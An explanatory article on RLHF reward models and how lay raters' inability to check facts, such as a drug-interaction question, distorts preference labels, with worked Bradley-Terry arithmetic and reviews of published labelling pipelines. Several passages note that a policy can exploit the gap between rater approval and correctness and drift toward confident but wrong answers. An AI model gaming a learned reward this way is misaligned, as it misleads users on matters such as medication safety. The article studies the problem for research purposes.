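# What happens to reward model training when raters lack the knowledge to judge answers

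## How do people's judgments become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text, which alone makes it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model that was given a sentence to complete about the American president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. A good answer is easier to recognise than to define, so RLHF uses comparisons instead of a definition. A person, called the rater, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any answer. The language model is then trained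 further to produce answers that score highly.

The method took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but a rater who lacks medical knowledge may not be able to tell whether an answer about medicine is right.

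Companies still collect such judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs, and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Developers who gather no new judgments can still train on a learned reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model to score every answer.

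### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version for language models, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user sends). The team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking contains several preference pairs, and each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt with a label for the one the rater judged better. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

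The team trained the reward model on these pairs. It was a language model with its last layer removed so that it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the final step, the language model being trained, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point to reduce the risk that it would find answers that scored well without being good. Raters take no part in this step, so their judgments affect the policy only through the reward model, although a team can repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons.

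The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards, the reward gap, enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

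Solving the formula for the gap turns a share of votes into a difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If 90% prefer A, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. At 60% it is 0.4 and at 99% it is 4.6. At 50% it is ln 1, which is 0.

Training finds the rewards by minimising a cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Write μ for the label, with 1 for a choice of A and 0 for a choice of B. The loss on one pair is then

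loss = −[μ · ln P(A over B) + (1 − μ) · ln P(B over A)]

Suppose ten raters judge the same pair, and nine choose A. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.41 with a gap of 1, and 0.33 with a gap of 2.2. At a gap of 5 it rises to 0.51, because the better fit to the nine labels no longer makes up for the much worse fit to the tenth. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of raters choosing A equals the observed 90%. When a pair has only one label, the gap keeps growing unless similar pairs with different labels limit it. This is one reason to be cautious about long training. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

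The larger the gap, the further the policy moves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the best possible policy under the usual penalty. That policy multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A gap of 2.2 multiplies those odds by about 9 when β is 1, and by about 81 when β is 0.5. A gap of 0 leaves them unchanged.

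Direct preference optimization (DPO), which that paper introduced, uses this relation to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but calculates the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so it depends on the same labels.

### One pair of answers, two raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two prescription drugs are safe to take together. Answer A, which is correct and hedged, says that the drugs can interact, that the danger depends on the dose and the patient's other conditions, and that the user should talk to a pharmacist before combining them. Answer B, which is wrong but confident, says that the drugs don't interact and the user can take both as normal. One rater is a pharmacist who knows about the interaction and sees that B could hurt someone. The other is a lay rater who has never heard of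 either drug and can judge the answers only by their wording.

Real datasets contain similar pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes one that asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. We can't tell from the label whether the rater knew the name, looked it up, or liked the fuller reply. This matters much more for the drug example than for a head of state, whose name anyone can check in a few seconds.

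Four different events can lie behind the labels on such pairs.

A tie is a judgment that two answers are about equally good. The pharmacist would never call A and B a tie, but might well do so if B were replaced by a correct answer worded differently from A. A "can't tell" label means that the rater can't judge the answers. It doesn't indicate whether they are equally good. An honest lay rater would give this label to A and B, even though the two differ greatly in quality.

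Raters disagree when they give different labels to the same pair, as when the pharmacist picks A and the lay rater picks B. A mistake is a label that differs from the one a fully informed rater would have given, such as the lay rater's choice of B. Collectively, mistakes are usually called label noise. Mistakes and disagreement often occur together, but either can occur alone. Three lay raters who all choose B agree but are all mistaken. Two pharmacists may disagree about which of two correct answers is clearer without either being wrong. A lay rater who picks A by tossing a coin has made no mistake in this sense, but the label reflects no knowledge.

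A data file can blur all of this:

| Event | In the drug example | What the file may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The pharmacist finds two correct answers equally good | 0.5 |
| "Can't tell" | The lay rater cannot judge A against B | 0.5, or a guess entered as A or B |
| Disagreement | The pharmacist picks A, the lay rater picks B | One A and one B, which average 0.5 |
| Mistake | The lay rater picks B | B |

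Summary statistics don't reveal the reasons behind raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and consider this high for a complex task. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the remaining 27% came from near-equal answers, differing tastes or ignorance, or how often the contractors agreed on a wrong judgment.

### No value for "I don't know"

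The Bradley-Terry formula has two outcomes, a win for A and a win for B, and their probabilities add up to one. The label can be a plain choice between them or a soft label, which is a number between 0 and 1. *RENEW* (2026), which applies preference learning to models of physical environments, describes a common format with one value for each possible winner and 0.5 for when the rater likes both equally. All the values on this scale describe how the two answers compare, so none of them can record that the rater doesn't know which is better.

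Entering "can't tell" as 0.5 wrongly shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose ten pharmacist labels split nine to one in favor of A, so the best-fitting gap is 2.2 and the model predicts a 90% preference for A. Each label's pull on the gap equals the predicted probability of A minus the label, so a lay rater's "can't tell", entered as 0.5, pulls the gap down with a force of 0.4. Adding ten such labels lowers the average label to 0.7 and the best-fitting gap to 0.85, although nobody has given any reason to think less of A. A label without information should exert no pull whatever the gap, and no fixed number between 0 and 1 has that property. Leaving the pair out avoids the problem, and Christiano and colleagues did this when raters declared two clips impossible to compare.

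Forcing raters to pick one answer makes the problem harder to see, because the lay rater's guess is recorded as a full 0 or 1, just like the pharmacist's considered judgment. The standard formula treats them the same because it has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, whereas real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The formula also has no separate outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds one, using older models that give ties a probability.

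What the reward measures therefore depends on what the raters could judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater used. The pharmacist used pharmacology, while the lay rater had only tone, length and plausibility to go on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a reward model learns human approval, and that a policy can exploit any difference between what people approve of and what is good. A milder version of the point holds even for careful raters. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

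### Facts that a rater cannot check

A hard-to-verify factual domain is a subject in which answers are right or wrong, but checking them takes expertise, sources or time that the rater lacks. For most people, drug interactions and much of tax law are hard to verify. The same subject can be easy for another rater to verify, as drug interactions are for a pharmacist.

Matters of taste are different because there is no fact to check. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which one they like more. More expertise should help two readers agree on the drug question, but not necessarily on the poems.

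A program can check answers to some tasks. In mathematics it can compare a final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests. Developers often train on such tasks using the program's score as the reward, without a rater. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program's score takes few resources to produce, is repeatable and is harder to game. It reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness.

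The drug question does not clearly fit common ways of sorting tasks. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) divides tasks into verifiable ones, with a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable ones, with subjective criteria such as aesthetics or creativity. The drug question has a ground truth, but a lay rater comparing two answers does not have access to it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses "hard-to-verify" for a different kind of problem, one with an objective answer that simple rules cannot grade because it takes reasoning to see that two expressions are equivalent. A grader for those problems can work from a reference solution. A grader could do the same for the drug question if a pharmacist wrote down the correct answer, but a pharmacist would have to do this for every such question.

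Preference data mixes these kinds of task. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 11.2% for brainstorming and 12.4% for answers to open questions, and the same loss function was used for all of them. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with other aims, such as accuracy, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

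## What do raters do when they cannot check an answer?

Google has reportedly asked raters to judge answers on subjects they don't know. Contractors who evaluated answers from its Gemini chatbot could once skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. In December 2024, new instructions barred them from skipping such prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Android Authority quotes the replacement rule, which was to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

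A rater who cannot check an answer can guess, judge it by visible features such as length and tone, or form an opinion on the spot. Telling these behaviours apart requires an experiment.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examines what contributes to an overall quality score. Crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition and factual errors, while a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

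A second experiment, with 1,500 texts, suggests that raters missed the factual errors rather than noticing and forgiving them. The researchers gave the models style instructions that the raters couldn't see. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for cautious, uncertain answers. A third asked for complex technical language, and a fourth for short, simple words. A different group of crowdworkers rated the style of the texts, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

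Because a change of style might also change how many errors a text contains, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The results below leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Style instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of texts | 20.3% of texts |
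| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Even if the crowdworkers were right about every text they marked as faulty, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty texts written without a style instruction. The share was more than half for cautious texts but only about one in eleven for assertive ones. Complex language made little difference to how many errors they reported.

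The researchers' own check covered only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. They also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The difference between their counts and the crowdworkers' is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

These raters could have looked things up, and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts, at a median hourly rate of about £13, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. Many of the errors they missed may therefore reflect a lack of time or effort rather than a lack of access to the facts. A lay rater judging the two answers about drug interactions would face the same time pressure and a harder search.

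Another result suggests that raters' general impression of a text affects how they judge its facts. In the first experiment, some texts answered a different prompt from the one shown. Raters were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, so they should have marked these texts as irrelevant but no less accurate. But they also reported more factual errors in them. Raters agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind of error.

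Assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the quality scores, or raters may see good answers as more assertive. They also report early signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

Besides tone, raters can see an answer's length, and in the same data they preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem. They can also count references much faster than they can read them, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

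### Opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Some respondents answer to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

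Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in preference data. They place raters' responses on a spectrum. A non-attitude, at one end, is a response with no opinion behind it, so it carries no information about what the rater values. A constructed preference, further along, is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but it might change with the wording or occasion. A genuine preference, at the other end, tends to stay the same over time and across wordings. The researchers also allow for measurement artifacts, such as a rater misreading the task.

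They looked for these responses in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. They paired very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

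In 44 cases, PRISM raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same exchange. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected the cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are in preference data as a whole.

In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract also reports a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings. In the detailed analysis, this is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, whose harm scores were 13.2 points lower on average. If less consistent raters tend to give lower scores, collecting more ratings from them won't cancel out that bias.

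It is unclear whether the new verdicts were better, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Part of the 13-point difference may come from how people use the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent and have a high average.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as another possible explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of it, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

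These data concern values, so the 18.6% and the 13 points don't measure how often raters get facts wrong. But the reasons people answer survey questions without having an opinion may well apply to raters too. A lay rater who must choose between two answers about drug interactions has the same motive to cooperate as a survey respondent, and the same wish not to look ignorant.

Checking whether a rater's responses stay the same is a better test of genuine preferences than of factual judgments. A stable response is evidence that a person holds a real view about values, but a rater can be consistently wrong about facts. Someone who always chooses the more confident answer would pass every consistency check and still choose the dangerous answer about the two drugs each time. Inconsistency is more informative, because if a rater picks A one week and B the next when only A is correct, one of the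 labels must be wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. But whether the difference is clear depends on the rater, as in the drug example.

### Lay raters and experts on the same answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared how lay people and physicians judged medical answers. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer questions from an online health platform, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers then showed 96 lay participants a mix of accurate GPT-3 answers, less accurate ones and doctors' answers, without saying who had written them.

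Participants judged 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers to be valid, along with 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They rejected only 13% of the answers that the physicians had doubts about. Some of those answers may not have been plainly wrong, since an answer could be labeled low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes".

The physicians were also biased. Those who didn't know the source of the answers rated GPT-3's and the doctors' about equally, while those who knew rated GPT-3's lower.

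Lay people did better in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice on common problems such as heartburn, rashes and chest pain. Five of the 15 were inaccurate. On average, about 23% of participants called an inaccurate answer accurate, with a range of 11% to 36% across the five answers. About another 19% gave a neutral response. Participants trusted inaccurate advice much less, rating it about two points lower on a seven-point scale.

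The kind of error may explain much of the difference between the two studies. One inaccurate answer claimed that heartburn is "never dangerous" and told the user to ignore it, and only 11% accepted it. Another attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% accepted it. Many adults know enough to doubt the first answer, but spotting the error in the second takes more medical knowledge. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions.

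They also found that tone made little difference, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues. But their participants barely noticed the tone. On average, they rated the confidence of the answers meant to sound tentative at 5.0 out of 7, and that of the confident ones at 4.9. The survey therefore can't show what happens when raters do perceive a difference in confidence, as they did in the earlier experiment. It also didn't vary accuracy and tone independently.

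Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have to detect subtler differences in quality. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected 90 answers that three models released in 2025 gave to patients' questions. Five physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model, but saw clear differences in quality between the models, including in accuracy and completeness. Ten lay people, who rated the answers for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness rather than accuracy, gave all three models similarly favourable ratings. For ChatGPT, lay people tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay group was small, but if its members had been choosing between answers for a preference dataset, they might well have preferred the less complete one because it was easier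 to read.

Raters can also agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares answers by physicians and by ChatGPT to real questions about medicines. Three evaluators with different levels of experience each judged 70 pairs and preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. Yet the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% of the physicians', the advanced evaluator in 33% and 7%, and the expert in 56% and 17%. The expert may have known more or may have been stricter, and one person at each level is too few to tell. Still, a beginner's choice can match an expert's when one answer is better in many ways. This is less likely when the answers differ only in a fact that the beginner doesn't know.

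Asking raters about their expertise does not reliably identify the knowledgeable ones. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students. The task didn't involve specialist facts, and the crowdworkers may have misunderstood what counted as expertise.

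Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every difference between crowdworkers and trained raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked 165 crowdworkers to classify political texts that three trained researchers had also classified. The crowdworkers agreed less with the researchers than recent language models did. But the crowdworkers disagreed with one another most on the texts that the researchers had also disagreed about, which suggests that some of the texts or instructions were ambiguous.

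### Does confidence track accuracy?

If raters know their limits, a company could ask how sure they are and give less weight to uncertain judgments. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One relied on noticing "a weird way to say it", which would not help with a fluently worded mistake.

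In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the rest were trivia.

The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The models' explanations therefore failed to convey much of the available information about which answers were likely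 to be wrong.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and they mostly deferred to the model, agreeing with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they did slightly worse than the model. They were right in 33% of those cases, and the model was right in 39%.

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Openings such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probability, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording doesn't match, relying on it can mislead raters. In the drug example, the correct answer is the hedged one, so a rater who relied on stated certainty would be more confident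 in the dangerous answer.

People can trust wrong answers more than correct ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants saw AI answers without explanations or sources. They agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the correct ones. When the answer was wrong, they were also more confident and spent about ten seconds less on the question. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. They don't expect the pattern to hold for questions in general, but it shows what can happen when a wrong answer is more plausible than the right one.

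People seem to notice when they lack the information to judge a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judging whether claims were true reported low confidence without supporting material. When they read retrieved passages or a model's explanation, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on judgments that turned out to be wrong. The time they spent on a judgment had almost no relation to whether it was correct. A rater comparing two chatbot answers always has something to read, and reading the answers may remove doubts that the rater should have.

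Some evidence suggests that raters' doubts contain useful information. For *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers checked claims against news articles and could say when they were uncertain. They agreed less on claims where someone had reported uncertainty. However, lower agreement does not prove lower accuracy, and these raters had the relevant articles in front of them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people were often fooled by certain fallacies, such as hasty generalisations, even though they were less confident about them. It also cites an earlier study in which people rated slightly false statements as accurate, but with lower confidence. In both cases people gave the wrong rating despite having some sense that they might be wrong, and a labelling form that asked only for the rating would not have recorded that doubt.

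## What happens to "can't tell" answers, ties and split votes in practice?

A rater's doubts can affect the reward only if the labelling form records them and the training code uses them. Christiano and colleagues gave raters one option for clips they couldn't compare, which were left out, and another for equally good clips, which were entered as 0.5. They also noted that the reward model can learn a good deal from ties, provided they aren't too common. The best-documented language model pipelines since then have not kept the two options separate.

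### The published rules

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Raters compared two answers on a five-point scale with "equally good" in the middle, which the team entered as a label of 0.5. The scale had no "can't tell" option, but the team made judging easier by having raters check whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, rather than whether the claim was true. A comparison still took about ten minutes on average.

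This would help with the drug question from the first section, where answer A is correct but hedged and answer B is wrong but confident. A lay rater could look in the cited source for a statement that the drugs are safe together, which takes far less knowledge than judging the interaction directly. But a source can be wrong or out of date. Raters also marked the support for individual claims, but the team trained the reward model only on the final overall comparison. Using some of the other ratings as an extra training signal didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

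At first, WebGPT's raters could flag a question that made no sense or that the model shouldn't answer, and skip the comparison. The team removed these flags late in the project because it felt raters were overusing them.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to give two answers the same rank if they seemed similar in quality, then dropped the ties before training. If a rater ranks four answers and ties two of them, the reward model trains on five pairs instead of six and gets no direct signal that the tied answers deserve the same score. Raters could skip a task if the request was very unclear, but this rule did not cover gaps in their own knowledge.

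*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, chose between two replies at each turn and indicated how strongly they preferred their choice. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest preference strength and weighted the rest equally. It told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. If a worker strongly preferred a reply because of such an address, Anthropic's filter would have kept the comparison.

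Meta chose a different rule for each of two generations of its Llama models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters had to pick an answer and then describe it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The last option combines a judgment about the answers with a statement about the rater. Meta kept these pairs and counted the chosen answer as the winner, but with a smaller margin, a number subtracted from the reward gap in the loss:

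loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))))

where m is the margin. A larger margin means that the gap must be wider before the loss becomes small. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 1 for a clear preference and 0 for an unsure one. When the two rewards are equal, the clear preference pushes them apart with a force of 0.73 and the unsure one with a force of 0.5. So a guess still moves the reward about two-thirds as much as a clear preference.

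Meta then tested how often its reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on new pairs. It agreed on 80.7% of the pairs in which raters called their choice significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%. Meta attributes the decline to subjectivity and to the subtle details that separate similar answers. Some of it may also come from raters guessing, but we can't tell how much because the option lumps near-ties together with uncertainty.

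For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports four levels of preference, none labelled "unsure": significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained on the two strongest levels and discarded the rest, treating the responses in those pairs as similar. A rater who couldn't judge a pair could show this only by choosing a weak preference, which removed the pair from the training data.

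Few of these rules cover split votes, because a pair often has only one judge. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Llama 3's raters judged replies in their own conversations, so the datasets record only one opinion of a pair even if a second person would have disagreed. Nvidia did collect scores from several raters for its HelpSteer2 dataset (2024), and excluded samples on which they disagreed strongly.

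| Pipeline | Options for an unsure rater | Treatment | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Equally good" or unable to compare | 0.5 for equal clips, no entry for incomparable ones | Pairs that the rater couldn't compare |
| Nakano and colleagues | "Equally good" | 0.5 | The difference between a tie and "can't tell" |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A shared rank | No entry | Evidence that two answers are equally good |
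| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | The weakest preference strength | No entry | Close pairs, and the strength of all other preferences |
| *Llama 2* | "Negligibly better/unsure", after a forced choice | A win with a smaller margin | The difference between a slight preference and a guess |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | "Slightly better" or "marginally better", after a forced choice | No entry | Close pairs and pairs that raters couldn't judge |
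| HelpSteer2 | Scores from several raters | No entry if raters disagree strongly | Questions that divided the raters |

Developers can also try to reduce the number of unsure judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of open reward models, uses guidelines that let human raters search the web and consult language models. Each pair also has tags for how objective and how controversial the task is. Language models then label more pairs under the same guidelines, with up to eight labelled pairs as examples. The objectivity tag could help separate factual questions that a rater can't check from matters of taste, which none of the forms in the table do.

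### One hundred judgments, three rewards

The same judgments can produce very different rewards under these rules. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about drug interactions. Twenty prefer A, the correct one, five prefer B, and 75 can't tell. A company could discard the 75 judgments, count each as half a win for A and half a win for B, or make the 75 raters choose. Suppose 60% of them would pick B if made to choose, because it sounds more confident.

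| Rule | Wins for A | Wins for B | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the 75 | 20 | 5 | ln(20/5) = 1.39 |
| Count them as half-wins | 57.5 | 42.5 | ln(57.5/42.5) = 0.30 |
| Force a choice | 50 | 50 | ln(50/50) = 0 |

With a penalty strength β of 1, the best policy multiplies its original odds of giving answer A rather than B by 4 under the first rule and by 1.35 under the second. Under the third, training on this pair doesn't change those odds, even though informed raters preferred A by four to one.

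Discarding the "can't tell" answers is right if the 25 people who answered are a good guide to what the other 75 would have said with more knowledge. They would be if the 25 were pharmacists and the 75 were not, but not if all 100 were lay raters and the 25 were just the most confident. Discarding also hides how little evidence remains. The best-fitting gap is the same for 20 votes against 5 as for 2,000 against 500, but 20 against 5 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4, at the usual 95% margin of error.

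Half-wins are right if the 75 raters mean that the answers are equally good, because 75 knowledgeable people seeing no difference is strong evidence of a small gap. But if they mean that they don't know, the reward gap depends on how many uninformed people the company happened to ask. With 150 of them instead of 75, it would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Half-wins do keep the policy from moving far on a question that few raters understand, but they weaken both the experts' votes and the lay raters' mistakes.

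Forcing a choice makes sense if unsure raters have useful hunches. If 60% of the 75 had leaned towards A, their hunches would have added some information, and the gap would have been 0.62. Forcing a choice also makes sense if the company wants to predict which answer people will choose, as it might for two poems. On a factual question, the result depends on which answer the unsure raters tend to guess. In this example, their guesses exactly cancel the informed votes, and if more than 60% of the unsure raters had picked B, the wrong answer would have received the higher reward.

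The published forms would produce different data from the same 100 people. Christiano and colleagues' rule would give a reward gap of 1.39. WebGPT's form would give 0.30 if the unsure raters chose "equally good". InstructGPT's form would give 1.39 if they entered ties, because InstructGPT dropped ties. Llama 2's form would keep all the guesses, so the votes would split 50-50, and only the different margins could tip the reward towards A.

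Under the rules for Anthropic's 2022 chatbot and Llama 3, the result would be 1.39 only if all 75 admitted to a weak preference. If 25 of them guessed but claimed a stronger preference, still splitting 60% for B and 40% for A, the data would contain 30 votes for A and 20 for B, and the gap would be 0.41. The rules remove a guess only when the rater reports doubt, and many people in the experiments described earlier were confident about answers they had misjudged.

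### How discarding thins out the hardest subjects

Discarding "can't tell" answers can give the right reward gap for one pair and still harm the dataset as a whole. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pairs about cooking and 1,000 about drug interactions. If raters can't judge 5% of the cooking pairs and 75% of the drug pairs, discarding those leaves 950 cooking pairs but only 250 drug pairs, so drug questions fall from half of the dataset to about a fifth.

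The remaining drug pairs will also be unusually easy to judge, since a lay rater could spot the worse answer in each, perhaps because it contained an absurd claim or ignored the question. The reward model then learns to penalise obvious errors about drugs but gets few examples of subtle ones, which are also harder for users to notice.

Discarding a pair that a rater can't judge removes the question as well as the label. Someone else might have been able to answer that question, and the remaining dataset doesn't show that it still needs an answer. Losing the label may matter little, because a rater who can't tell has no useful label to give. The low agreement on Llama 2's "negligibly better/unsure" pairs supports this to some extent, since a reward model that can barely predict raters' choices probably has little to learn from them.

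Meta's work on Llama 3 provides some evidence that removing difficult examples can hurt a model's performance. To clean up the coding examples that the model learned to imitate, the team had earlier versions of Llama 3 award one point for correct code and one for good style, and at first kept only the examples with both points. Scores on later benchmarks fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts. The team solved the problem by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed the filter. These examples weren't preference pairs, and a model judged them instead of a person, but a filter for clear preferences could easily have the same side effect because clear preferences are rarer on hard questions.

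A reward model with hardly any training data about drugs must still score answers about them, so it relies on patterns from other subjects. If detailed, confident answers about cooking were usually better, it may give high scores to detailed, confident answers about drugs.

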